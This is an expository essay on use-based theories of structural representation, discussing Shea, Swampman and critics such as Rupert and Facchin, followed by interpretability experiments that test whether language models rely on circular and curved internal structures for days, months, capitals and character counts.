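A useful correspondence may even begin by accident. Neurons can fall spontaneously into repeating cycles, and a cycle with ten stages corresponds to every other ten-stage cycle in the world, which might include the life cycle of a perennial plant. If the brain began to use the intervals between the neural stages to work out the much longer intervals between the plant's stages, and this explained the brain's success, the neural cycle would represent the plant's life cycle without itself having to change.

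### When the match is only approximate

The definition of structural correspondence requires an exact match, which real brains almost never achieve. Shea therefore allows a correspondence to be approximately instantiated. Suppose a mapping pairs a certain delay between two place cells with a distance of 1 cm. If the two spots are 1.1 cm apart, the mapping is slightly wrong on that occasion, but it may still explain why the rat chose a route close to the shortest. We can measure the mapping's accuracy by comparing the distance it gives with the real distance on every occasion that contributed to the rat's success, then adding up the errors, perhaps giving more weight to the occasions that mattered most.

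Shea's account also handles cases where two place cells correspond to the same location. If one activates the other, the map represents their locations as a small distance apart, when the real distance is zero. Despite this small inaccuracy, the map as a whole can still explain how the rat gets around.

Allowing approximate matches brings back some of the excess of candidate mappings that the two conditions removed, because one can translate delays into distances in endlessly many slightly different ways. Greater accuracy generally makes a candidate better, but Shea does not simply choose the most accurate one, because the explanation has to account for how often the rat succeeded. If the rat often took a slightly long route, a mapping on which its map was always perfectly accurate would not explain those detours.

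### The evidential test

Shea proposes a test to help find the correspondence that fixes content. For each candidate, we ask how the system's chances of performing its task functions would change if the match were more or less accurate. The best candidate is the one whose accuracy makes the greatest difference to those chances.

Shea applies the test to a 2016 experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, who trained people on silhouettes of birds with varying leg and neck lengths. The participants had to change one silhouette into another, and showed that they had learned how the two dimensions fit together. Brain scans revealed a matching structure in their neural activity, in which the distance between two activity patterns corresponded to the difference between two birds. Shea compares three things this neural distance might correspond to: difference in both legs and neck, difference in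 leg length alone, and difference in overall size.

A small calculation shows how these can diverge. Suppose we measure a bird's overall size by adding its leg and neck lengths, and we want to turn one bird into another by making the changes in the left-hand column.

| Change needed | Distance in legs and neck | Difference in legs alone | Difference in overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs 4 cm longer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
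| Neck 4 cm longer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Legs 4 cm longer, neck 4 cm shorter | 5.7 | 4 | 0 |

Someone who relied on leg length alone would not notice that the second bird needed a longer neck. Someone who relied on overall size would treat the two birds in the last row as the same. According to Shea, a more accurate match with leg length would therefore help people make efficient changes, but less than a more accurate match with both dimensions would. A more accurate match with overall size would make almost no difference and might even make performance worse, so the test favours the two-dimensional correspondence over both alternatives.

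The result depends on what people had to do. If the experimenters had rewarded them only for matching leg length, accuracy about necks would have stopped mattering, and the test would have favoured a different candidate. The test also need not favour the correspondence that is usually most accurate. Prey animals often run from noises when there is no predator, so their alarm states may match noises far better than they match predators. But running helps them only when a predator is there, so a better match with predators has the most direct effect on whether they escape.

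Shea admits that in some cases the test may be empty, indeterminate or of little practical use. It applies only to candidates that already matter to the system, so it cannot replace the search for a direct causal explanation. It also cannot distinguish between two candidates whose matches always gain or lose accuracy together.

### The indeterminacy that remains

The test helps to decide how precise the rat's map is. A mapping that turns delays into "quite close" and "far apart" explains the rat's performance less well than one that gives a distance such as 22.4 cm, if greater accuracy in the finer distances would help the rat find better routes. But several fine-grained mappings with slightly different scales may explain its performance equally well, in which case Shea says the content is indeterminate between them.

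The same applies to the locations the cells represent. They might be absolute positions in space, positions relative to landmarks, or positions relative to one another. The distances between them might also be absolute or relative. Choosing the shortest route cannot settle which kind of distance is represented, because the same route would still be shortest if every distance in the arena doubled. A rat that also had to judge whether it could reach the food before it tired would have a use for absolute distance.

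Shea also leaves open whether place cells pick out locations as names do or as "here" does. He accepts some indeterminacy in so simple a system, as he does with the frog's signal. This seems reasonable for the rat's map, because the remaining candidates all concern spatial layout and would lead to much the same explanation of how the rat finds food. Leaving open whether a structure represented space or light, or months or musical notes, would be a more serious concession.

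### Does content need a history?

Task functions usually depend on the past, which exposes Shea's theory to a standard objection to teleosemantics. In the objection's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a human being. He walks and talks like anyone else, but nothing about him has been selected, learned or designed. If content requires a history, he has no thoughts about anything, at least at first.

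Shea accepts part of this conclusion. His theory implies that a swamp rat's place cells would represent nothing at the moment the rat appeared, and he argues for this result. But the theory concerns simple systems below the level of conscious thought, so it does not imply that Swampman's beliefs have no content.

A hypothetical swamp creature, Catcher, reliably catches moving objects. Another, Misser, reliably reaches slightly to one side, so the objects bounce off its hand. Neither outcome has yet benefited either creature, though we may want to say that Catcher succeeds and Misser fails. If whatever a creature reliably did counted as success, Misser's misses would be successes. If a chance event then made Catcher behave exactly like Misser, Shea argues, its present dispositions could not settle whether it was making mistakes or succeeding at a new task. A theory also has to allow for systems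 that fail reliably, such as a guided missile that always lands a kilometre north of its target because it misrepresents its position.

Some philosophers would define success by the future instead of the past, so that an outcome is a success if it is likely to help the creature survive or reproduce. Shea rejects this because almost any outcome would help in some circumstances. Also, an outcome's later usefulness cannot explain why a creature produces it now.

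The history that Shea's theory requires can be very short. Once Catcher has caught a few objects and learned from the results, catching them becomes one of its task functions, and later misses can count as failures. Shea contrasts this with standard teleosemantics, which he takes to imply that a creature with no evolutionary past has no states with content, even after a long life of learning.

His reply still has a drawback. A swamp rat with a complete map of its surroundings would take the shortest route to food on its first journey, just as an ordinary rat would, and the match between its place cells and the ground would explain how it got there so quickly. Shea can accept that explanation while denying that the cells represent anything yet, because the rat's past does not explain why it has the map. Anyone who thinks a match counts as representation as soon as it guides behaviour will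 find it arbitrary to treat the two rats differently. Shea's argument is stronger when the swamp rat takes a route that misses the food, because nothing in its history makes that route a mistake.

Robert Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, disputes Shea's assumption that representations explain success and failure. He argues that cognitive scientists mainly explain departures from a null hypothesis, the prediction that two things are unrelated. In a reading test, the null hypothesis is that what people write will not correlate with the page they have just read. Their answers do correlate with it, and scientists try to model the processes responsible. A parent may call the result a success or a failure, but scientists do not need to describe it that way in their model. Similarly, hurricanes are bad and sunny days are good, but meteorologists do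 not set out to explain badness and goodness.

Rupert also gives examples where it is hard to say what success would be. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. One patient has delusions of grandeur, and another believes that he is dead. Psychologists will probably explain these cases by appealing to representations, but neither writing "lamp" nor having one delusion instead of another is obviously a success or a failure. Defining success by people's own goals would not help, because those goals, like the desires in success semantics, already have content. Biological goals such as food and shelter do not obviously lead to behaviour such as doodling on a notebook cover.

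Rupert doubts that Shea can reply that a representation gets its content from occasions when it leads to success and keeps that content on other occasions. For Shea, two states belong to the same representational type only if the system processes them in the same way, and the processing behind a delusion may be very different from that behind ordinary success.

Parts of Shea's book, published three years before this criticism, bear on the dispute. His conditions are only sufficient, and he limits them to fairly simple systems, so a delusion or a doodle does not refute them. He also defines success descriptively, so that an outcome counts as a success if selection, learning or survival has stabilised outcomes of that kind, whether or not anyone thinks it good. Rupert grants that much of the framework might remain useful without the emphasis on success, since scientists could still explain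 how a robust pattern of behaviour became stable.

This change would make little difference to the rat's map. The rat's journeys depart from chance in a way that may correlate with both space and light, so the correlation alone does not determine which of them the map represents. The explanation of how the journeys became a habit settles this, because food rewarded the rat for reaching a place. Rupert's objection therefore damages the claim that all representation depends on success more than it damages Shea's account of what this map represents.

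### Two questions about exploitation

Williams, who applies the account to language models, divides exploitation into two questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the internal relation makes a difference to later processing. The second, success relevance, is whether the system's success depends on how well the internal relation matches the external one. This second question combines Shea's requirements that the external relation matter to the system and that the match help to explain what the system achieves.

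A structure can meet the first condition but not the second. Williams imagines that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its activity patterns, and those distances may help it catch flies. But moving the asteroids would not affect how well the frog catches flies, so its brain does not represent the asteroids.

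The two questions also require different evidence. A researcher can test causal sensitivity by changing the relation inside the system and observing what happens. Success relevance depends on the system's surroundings and its tasks. In the twelve-state example, an experiment on the operation alone could therefore show that the network is sensitive to "one step on" without settling whether its states stand for months or notes.

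## Whether structure still matters once use fixes content

If use decides which of many mappings counts, structure may seem to play no part in fixing content. In Millikan's scrambled bee code, for example, the workers' reactions give each dance a distance whether or not the code is orderly, so the order adds nothing to the content. A defender of structural representation could reply that a structure includes whatever pattern the consumers' reactions impose. But then every system that reacts usefully has a matching structure, because we can derive one from its reactions. To avoid both results, the defender needs an account in which use selects a structure without creating it.

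### Gallistel and the look-up table

For Gallistel, a brain process represents part of the environment if the two share a "functioning" isomorphism, meaning the animal solves problems in one domain with operations that belong to the other. Shea notes that Gallistel also wants the isomorphism to be rich, with many brain operations corresponding to operations in the world. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, restates the account as three conditions: there is a homomorphism between the internal and external systems, the external system's causal influence sets up and sustains it, and the internal system guides behaviour towards the external one.

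Gallistel calls an isomorphism direct if the two sides have formally the same properties, as when distances on paper match distances on the ground. It is indirect if the match depends on an interpretive code. Shea rejects indirect isomorphisms because they would let in a mere look-up table.

Suppose a network stores the months as twelve unrelated vectors and has a 144-entry table that gives the answer for each month and each number of steps from 0 to 11. We can define a relation V that holds between two vectors when the table gives the second month as one step after the first. V matches the calendar only because the entries are correct. If the one-step entry for August were wrong, V would be wrong too. Explaining the network's success by V's match with the calendar would therefore just repeat that its answers are right.

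In the network whose states lie on a circle, by contrast, the angle between the states for August and September is 30 degrees however the decoder uses them, so this relation has the independence that Shea requires.

### Whether independence removes the circularity

Shea argues that the definition of "exploitable structural correspondence" is not circular, because neither of its two conditions mentions exploiting. The phrase may sound circular because it seems to imply that a correspondence fixes content because the system uses it, and that the system can use it because it is usable.

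That answers the charge about definitions, but the match between the model and the world must also be able to explain success. It can if the match can fail while the use stays the same. If someone moves a wall in the rat's arena overnight, the rat plans exactly as before, but the links between its place cells no longer fit the layout. The way the rat plans determines that co-activation is the relation that counts, but not whether co-activation matches distance.

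It can be hard to separate the relation from the process that uses it. If the rat plans by letting activity spread through the links, the links are both the structure and part of the machinery that uses it. They are still independent of that use in the relevant sense, because the rat can form them by exploring before it uses them to plan.

Linear independence is also easy to achieve in a large network. If none of the look-up network's twelve vectors is a weighted sum of the others, a single matrix can always turn each month's vector into the next month's. That relation holds among the vectors whether or not anything uses it. A network could even apply the matrix, which would amount to storing twelve separate associations in one operation.

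Shea's requirement that processing treat the relation systematically does more to exclude this case. Someone could change the matrix's step from August to September without altering the other eleven, whereas one rule covers every step on the circle, so changing it changes them all. But a network might use one rule for some months and separate associations for the rest, so the difference between using a structure and looking up answers is partly a matter of degree.

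### Detectors that match what they detect

Several critics argue that structural representations do not differ in kind from detectors (also called receptors), internal states that reliably accompany some condition. Nirshberg and Shapiro hold that the two differ only in degree. Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that every detector is structurally similar to what it detects.

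A fuel gauge shows why this is plausible. If its needle can take a hundred positions, the relation "lower than" among the positions matches the relation "less fuel than" among the states of the tank. With ten positions, the match is coarser but still holds. It also holds with two positions, when the gauge is just a warning light.

The example shows that detectors have structural correspondences, which is unsurprising because such correspondences are easy to find. But a detector need not rely on the correspondence it has. Facchin describes a thought experiment by Gładziejewski and Miłkowski about the metal strip in a thermostat, which normally gets longer as the room gets warmer. In the thought experiment, the strip's lengths do not follow the order of the temperatures, but each length still goes with one temperature and triggers the right response. The thermostat would work as well as before,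 so an ordinary thermostat does not use the match between the order of the lengths and the order of the temperatures.

Facchin replies that the thermostat must still exploit a match in timing between changes in its strip and changes in the room's temperature. If the room takes ten minutes to go from cool to warm, the strip must also take ten minutes to go from its state for cool to its state for warm. Otherwise the strip will be in the wrong state, and the thermostat will malfunction. Facchin concludes that every system that relies on a detector exploits at least this correspondence.

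This does not show that the thermostat is sensitive to the relation in Shea's sense. It malfunctions because the strip is in the wrong state now, and without a memory it would respond to that state the same way whatever came before. If the strip was wrong an hour ago but is correct now, the furnace operates correctly. The timing matches only because the individual states are correct. According to Facchin, Nirshberg and Shapiro themselves accept that the vervets' three alarm calls together are not a structural representation of the predators' heights. Their claim is about each detector individually.

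Facchin's larger aim is to show that structural representations fail the job description challenge, which William Ramsey (not Frank Ramsey) set in 2007. The challenge is to explain what makes an internal state function as a representation, beyond its having content. A gun's firing pin shows why detectors seem to fail. When the pin touches the bullet, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin because of this connection. But the pin just relays the effect of the trigger pull, and nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

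Gładziejewski tried to meet the challenge with four conditions modelled on maps:

- the vehicle is structurally similar to its target;
- the system uses this similarity to guide its actions towards the target;
- the vehicle can do this without causal contact with the target;
- the system can detect the vehicle's errors.

Facchin argues that some detectors meet all four conditions, and that because detectors fail the challenge, structural representations must fail it too. But one could equally conclude that a detector that meets all four is a representation. Facchin assumes for the sake of argument that a theory such as Shea's can supply the content, so the dispute is about what counts as a representation. A use theorist could lose that dispute and still hold that use selects the target.

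### Plants, crickets and the word "structural"

Morgan agrees that there is no real distinction between structural representations and detectors, and adds that even plants have structural representations. Many plants have an internal clock whose cycle is synchronized with day and night. If such a cycle represents the time of day, structural representation can't be what distinguishes minds from everything else. Morgan thinks philosophers have overlooked this because they confuse structural representations with the mental models that people use in memory and imagination. A use theorist can accept all of this, since a theory of what a plant's clock represents doesn't have to imply that the plant thinks.

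Another of Morgan's arguments does bear on the target. William Ramsey had to explain why a rat's map represents its surroundings and not an arrangement of stars in Andromeda with the same layout. One of his answers was that the map represents the surroundings because scientists posit it to explain how the rat finds its way around. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite contents until scientists studied them. If that is unacceptable, something about the rat must determine the target. Morgan suggests the causes that shape the map and the behaviour it guides. Use-based theories rely mainly on the behaviour.

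Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, suggests that the two sides have been arguing about different things because they define structural representation differently. The weaker definition requires the correspondence to explain how a system succeeds by using its individual vehicles, while the stronger one requires it to explain how the system succeeds by also using the relations among them.

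Artiga's example is a cell in a nocturnal cricket's ear that switches on when it picks up a bat's ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The relation between the two firing rates then corresponds to the relation between the two frequencies, and the cricket escapes because the cell is in each state at the right time. This meets the weaker definition but not the stronger one, because the cricket responds to the ultrasound and has no use for the relation between the cell's two states. A map used to travel from Paris to Berlin meets the stronger definition, because the traveller relies on the distances and connections between its dots.

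The stronger definition therefore excludes simple detectors, but Artiga doubts that it gives defenders everything they want. Many of them claim that using a correspondence makes a mechanism a clear case of representation. Artiga considers tightening the definition further, for example by requiring many usable relations or the ability to work offline, but worries that these extra features may then explain why a mechanism counts as a representation, and that the mechanisms with them may not form a single scientific kind. According to *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Facchin has since argued that there are at least four distinct types.

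Artiga explicitly leaves aside what determines content, and the criticism does little to weaken the claim that use fixes it. If "structural representation" covers four different mechanisms, use could still select the target in each. But an experimenter then couldn't learn from the label alone which relation the system uses or how the system uses it.

### What structure adds

Structure would still not matter if a system could get the same contents from a set of separate correlations. Shea gives a case where it doesn't matter. Suppose someone writes a list of names and stipulates that the relative size of the lettering represents the people's relative heights. Relations among the sizes then represent relations among the heights, but because the writer stipulated it. The lettering would have the same content even if the writer had got everyone's height wrong.

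Shea's imagined new place cell is different, because no correlation gives it a location and its content has to come from its links.

A critic might reply that a bee's dance at an angle no bee has used before also gets its content without any past correlation of its own. Shea classes the dances as an organized family of signals, a term from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In such a family, similar vehicles carry similar contents, as when similar firing rates represent similar numbers of items (Shea 2023, *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*). This organization is useful because even a slightly inaccurate dance sends the workers in roughly the right direction. But a worker can read a new dance from its angle alone, whereas nothing would give the new place cell a location if its links to the other cells were cut.

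The links also carry information, because two linked cells are more likely than others to stand for neighbouring places. One could therefore argue that correlation is enough to explain what is represented. Shea replies that using a relation for the information it carries is different from using a structural correspondence. When you look at something close, your eyes turn inwards. Suppose one neuron's firing rate represents the angle of the left eye and another's represents the angle of the right. The difference between the rates then correlates with the object's distance, and the brain could use it to guide your hand. The brain would be using a relation between two vehicles, but that relation represents the object's distance rather than a relation between the two eye angles. A link between place cells, by contrast, represents a relation between the places those cells represent.

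A correspondence can also be useful when it carries no information. Shea borrows Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail carries no information about Churchill, but someone who noticed the likeness could use it to compare the length of Churchill's nose with the distance between his eyes. Shea's neural cycle that happens to match the life cycle of a plant would work the same way. Gallistel's account, as Morgan states it, would exclude such cases because the world did not produce the match.

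These cases are imaginary, and we can't use them to judge how often structure works alone, because learning in real brains and trained networks usually produces correlations along with structure. But the ant's trail does resolve the dilemma. The trail would fit many other faces equally well, and the person using it makes Churchill the target. That person does not set the trail's proportions, however, and these give the right answer only if they match Churchill's face.

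### One structure with several users

So far, each structure has had one use. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, argue that the same vehicle often takes part in several correspondences at once. One part of the brain might classify a pattern of activity in the visual cortex by the shape of the object the animal sees, while another classifies the same pattern by the object's motion.

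They describe each correspondence as a match between two classifications, each of which sorts particular items, called tokens, into types. A program that reads typed pages provides an example. On one side are ink marks, sorted by shape, and on the other are the codes that the program stores, sorted by letter. One function, f-down, takes each stored code b back to the mark it came from. Another, f-up, takes each shape a to a letter. The match is exact if, for every code b and every shape a,

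f-down(b) has shape a if and only if b is of the letter type f-up(a).

A mark is A-shaped exactly when the program has stored it as an A. Because real systems make mistakes, Mamak and Miłkowski also allow a looser match, where this condition holds for at least some tokens and types. Countless unwanted matches would satisfy the looser version. They accept that resemblance is not enough for representation, and they require later processes to use the match to guide action and detect errors.

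If several processes use the same structure, we cannot fully say what it represents without specifying the process. Use-based theories can easily accommodate this, because each process may need a different match in order to succeed. However, we cannot then assume that a structure has just one target. An experimenter who finds that one process uses a ring of states to represent months has not shown that every process does.

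A system with several correspondences can also check one against another. For Mamak and Miłkowski, a state represents something only if the system can make such checks. A frog that swallows dummies without registering a conflict between its eyes and its tongue may therefore represent nothing. This is stricter than Millikan's view or Shea's, on which the frog can be wrong without ever finding out. Under the stricter condition, fewer systems would have representations, and a signal's content could be limited to matters on which the system can detect its own errors.

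Mamak and Miłkowski also answer Kohár's objection that the structure of the vehicles is enough to explain success, so their similarity to something in the world is superfluous. If that were right, success would not depend on a match with anything, and use would have no target to select. They reply that similarity is a relation between two things, so the structure of one of them cannot determine whether it holds. For example, the links between place cells in the rat's map explain why it takes a particular route, but the same links would lead it astray in an arena with a different layout, so to explain why the route is short, we have to mention the arena too.

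## Testing which internal relation a network relies on

A match between a network's states and the world can explain the network's success only if the network responds to the relation that does the matching. Researchers usually begin looking for such a relation with a probe, a small model that they train to read a property off the network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard form of a linear probe:

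ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. If the probe predicts the right month for sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the month.

A network may not use the information that a probe can decode from it, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that early work largely assumed it did. GPT-2, for example, arranges the months in a circle, but when Engels and colleagues gave it 144 questions such as "Four months from January is", it got 10 right, no better than guessing. Mistral 7B got 125 right and Llama 3 8B got 143. GPT-2 may use its circle for something else, but the circle doesn't enable it to do calendar sums.

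A probe can also mislead about the form of the information. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The counts lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A linear probe still accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count, much as you can tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height alone. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the counts lie along a straight line.

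### Harding's three criteria

To close the gap between presence and use, Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation vector could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

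A successful probe is enough to show that activations carry information about a property. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about Z before seeing h minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error, measured in bits, is never lower than the remaining uncertainty. With twelve equally likely months, H(Z) is about 3.6 bits, so a probe with an average error of 0.5 bits shows that the activations carry at least about 3.1 bits about the month.

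Testing whether a network uses information about Z requires an intervention. Harding proposes reducing that information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. Because nobody knows how the later layers use the information, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention must make every plausible, successful probe for Z less certain, where "plausible" might mean linear and no larger than necessary. In practice, a researcher would train several such probes and treat them as a sample.

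The other difficulty is that the same activations carry information about many properties. Suppose a model has to complete "The man with the children [blank] at us", and we try to erase whether each noun is singular or plural. If we also scramble the model's analysis of the sentence's grammar, the model may fail because of that rather than because it lost the information about number. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions after the erasure as before it. No experimenter can check every other property, so experiments meet this requirement only to a degree.

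The output must also get worse in the expected way. If the model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, erasing number should move both towards 50%. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance might suffer, but it would still distinguish singular from plural.

In Harding's example of misrepresentation, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would shift its activations towards "noun", hold other properties steady, and see whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. In a similar experiment described in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at examples designed to test subject-verb agreement.

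*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third criterion because misrepresentation alone does not explain failure, and objects that the criteria make representation relative to a task. These objections have little force for a use-based theory, which needs room for error and, in Shea's version, already ties content to what a system does. But Harding lets the researcher choose the task, whereas Shea's task functions depend on the system's history.

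### Three kinds of intervention

The main methods are easy to follow in the twelve-state network, where August is s7 and the month six months later is "February".

In an ablation, the experimenter removes something from the activations by replacing it with zero or with its average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the network as usual. Replacing s7 with the average of all twelve states would move it to the centre of the circle, which carries no information about the starting month. If calendar answers fall to chance while other abilities remain intact, this is evidence that the network uses what was removed. For comparison, the experimenter can remove a randomly chosen part of the same size. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this logic to grammatical properties of language models and found that removing some of them affected predictions more than removing others. An ablation that has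 no effect is evidence against use, unless another part of the network holds a copy of the information.

In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations and checks whether the output shifts as predicted. The vector is often the average activation on one set of inputs minus the average on another. Adding s10 − s7 to the state for August gives the state for November, so the answer should change from "February" to "May". But adding the same vector to the state for another month usually gives a point off the circle. Steering a circular structure in a straight line may therefore give poor results even though the network relies on the circle.

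An interchange intervention uses two inputs. The experimenter runs the network on "six months after March" and records the state for March, then runs it on "six months after August" with the recorded state in place of s7, the state for August. If the state carries the starting month, the answer should change to "September". If the answer remains "February", the later steps did not rely on that state. Any other result suggests that the swap damaged the network or that the experimenter has misunderstood how the network calculates the answer. Researchers report the proportion of swaps that give the predicted answer.

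According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), learning to make such swaps for a property requires pairs of inputs that differ only in that property. The paper studies an alternative, causal probing, which removes or alters the property using a trained probe as a guide and so does not need such pairs.

### Why changing one state is not enough

All of these methods can show that a network uses a state without showing that it uses any structure. The network that looks up each answer in a table, for example, stores the months as twelve unrelated vectors. If we replace its vector for August with its vector for March, its answer changes from "February" to "September", just as it did in the network with the circle, even though no relation among the vectors affects the answer.

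Shea's condition of causal sensitivity requires more, because the same distance, angle or offset must have the same kind of effect wherever it occurs. An experimenter can test this by working out the operation for "one month later" from a few months and applying it to the rest. In the network with the circle, the 30-degree rotation that takes January to February also takes August to September. In the look-up network, a matrix fitted to four of the steps will generally fail on the other eight. A matrix fitted to all twelve steps could succeed in either network, so the test must include months not used in the fitting.

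It also matters where the network uses the relation. It can do so when comparing two states or when moving from one state to another. A decoder that turns each state into a word separately does neither, so it may produce ordered outputs from ordered states without relying on the order.

### One offset for many capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tested an offset on many pairs of words. When GPT2-Medium answers "What is the capital of Poland?", its activations at layer 18 point to the word "Poland". In the next layer, a feedforward block, which processes each position in the text separately, adds a vector that makes them point to "Warsaw". The researchers extracted this vector and tested whether it would also turn other countries into their capitals.

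They gave the model strings such as "table mug free China", repeated so that it would predict "China" next. Nothing in the text pointed to capitals. They then replaced the output of the feedforward blocks in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Polish example. Across 248 countries and territories, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth to about third in the model's ranking of next words, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. For US states, the average rank of the correct capital rose from about 17th to fourth.

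The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases for countries and 20% for US states. The researchers suspect that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, and they also blame the way it splits names into pieces. The model occasionally produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The same procedure had a smaller effect on capitals in a larger model, GPT-J.

A vector can work on new countries without being an offset between countries and capitals. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that adding a country–capital vector to GPT-J made it continue a sentence about visiting Italy with "Rome" and one about Mongolia with "Ulaanbaatar". That vector might work as an instruction that causes later layers to look up each capital separately. Such a lookup is less likely in Merullo and colleagues' experiment, because the six blocks they replaced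 gave the same output for every country and so could not look anything up. The information that distinguished Beijing from Warsaw had to come from the state for the country or from the remaining attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

They also found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, or a verb and its past tense. We should expect this if the model uses an offset, since adding the same vector to two different points can't bring them to the same place. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model treats a relation similarly across many pairs, though the failures suggest that it doesn't do so for all of them.

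### Intervening on the circle of days

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rely on their circular representations of days and months. They projected the activations onto the five directions in which they varied most, then trained a linear probe to map the result onto a circle with the days or months evenly spaced around it. To change "Monday" to "Thursday", they moved the activations to Thursday's point on the circle. They set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could influence the answer.

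They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months, and measured how far the model's preference shifted from the original answer to the correct one for the new day or month. In early layers, changing the circle alone had almost as much effect as replacing the whole layer with activations from a question about the new day. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last word of the prompt.

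Training the probe to look for a circle might have biased the result, but the researchers also tried a plane that sparse autoencoders had found in Mistral's activations without being given the order of the days. Intervening in this plane worked only slightly less well in the layer where the autoencoders had found it, and much better two layers earlier.

They then moved the activations to points all over the plane, at 100 angles and from the centre out to twice the normal radius. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The vectors for the days differ in length as well as direction, so the model could have relied on either. This result suggests that it relies mainly on direction.

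It does not show that the model calculates by rotation. A network could divide the plane into seven sectors, convert each to the name or number of a day, and do the sum elsewhere. Its answers would depend on the angle in the same way. This is a realistic possibility because Feucht and colleagues found that a closely related Llama model does its month sums without moving around its circle.

### Comparing two counts

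The study of character counting provides stronger evidence that a model uses a relation. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text broken into lines of a fixed width. To do this, it must compute how many characters are left in the line and whether the next word will fit. It receives the text as numbered chunks, so its input doesn't show where the margin is. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it generally put the breaks in the right places.

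The researchers first established that the model uses its count of the characters in the current line. Removing the six-dimensional space that contains the curve greatly worsened the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. They compared this with removing a random six-dimensional space. They then took a sentence in which the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. The model's choice between the word and a line break changed accordingly, even when they altered the activation only within the six dimensions.

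The evidence so far concerns individual states. Evidence about a relation comes from attention heads, which compare a vector at the current position with vectors at earlier positions and draw information from the best matches. At each line break, the model stores the width of the line that just ended, and the vectors for these widths form their own curve. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that compare the current count with that width. Cosine similarity measures the match: it is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Before a head acts, the similarity between a count and the equal width is at most about 0.25. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count has a similarity near 1 with a slightly larger width.

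The head therefore responds most strongly when only a few characters remain, whether the line is 60 characters wide or 140. The same weights produce the same response to a given difference between count and width across many pairs, as sensitivity to a relation requires. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Several heads use different offsets, and the model needs more than one because the first gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. When the researchers tested the heads on text, each responded most at a different distance from the end of the line, as they had expected from the weights.

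The curve also helps to explain how the comparison works. If counts and widths lay on straight lines through the origin, comparing them this way would amount to multiplying two numbers, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking when the count came close to the width. On a curve, a rotation can place that peak at a chosen distance from the margin. The researchers also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the mechanism and so distort the model's estimate of position.

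### Steering along a curve

If activations lie on a curve, moving them in a straight line can take them through regions they never normally occupy. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving activations in a straight line with moving them along the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, which give each possible answer a probability. On questions about weekdays, the model gives most of the probability to one day and some of the rest to its neighbours, so the outputs form a loop, as the activations do.

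Distances along the two curves matched closely:

| Task | Correlation with distance along the activation curve | Correlation with straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The researchers then replaced the model's activations with each of 50 points along each path. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Overall, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs on the straight path as on the curve.

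They also searched for activations that would make the outputs change smoothly from one answer to another. The paths they found resembled the original curve more than a straight line did, though the resemblance was weaker in the case of ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model whose predictions formed a bell curve centred on 300. Steering in a straight line towards 700 made the predictions too spread out by the time their centre reached 500, while steering along the curve in activation space preserved their shape.

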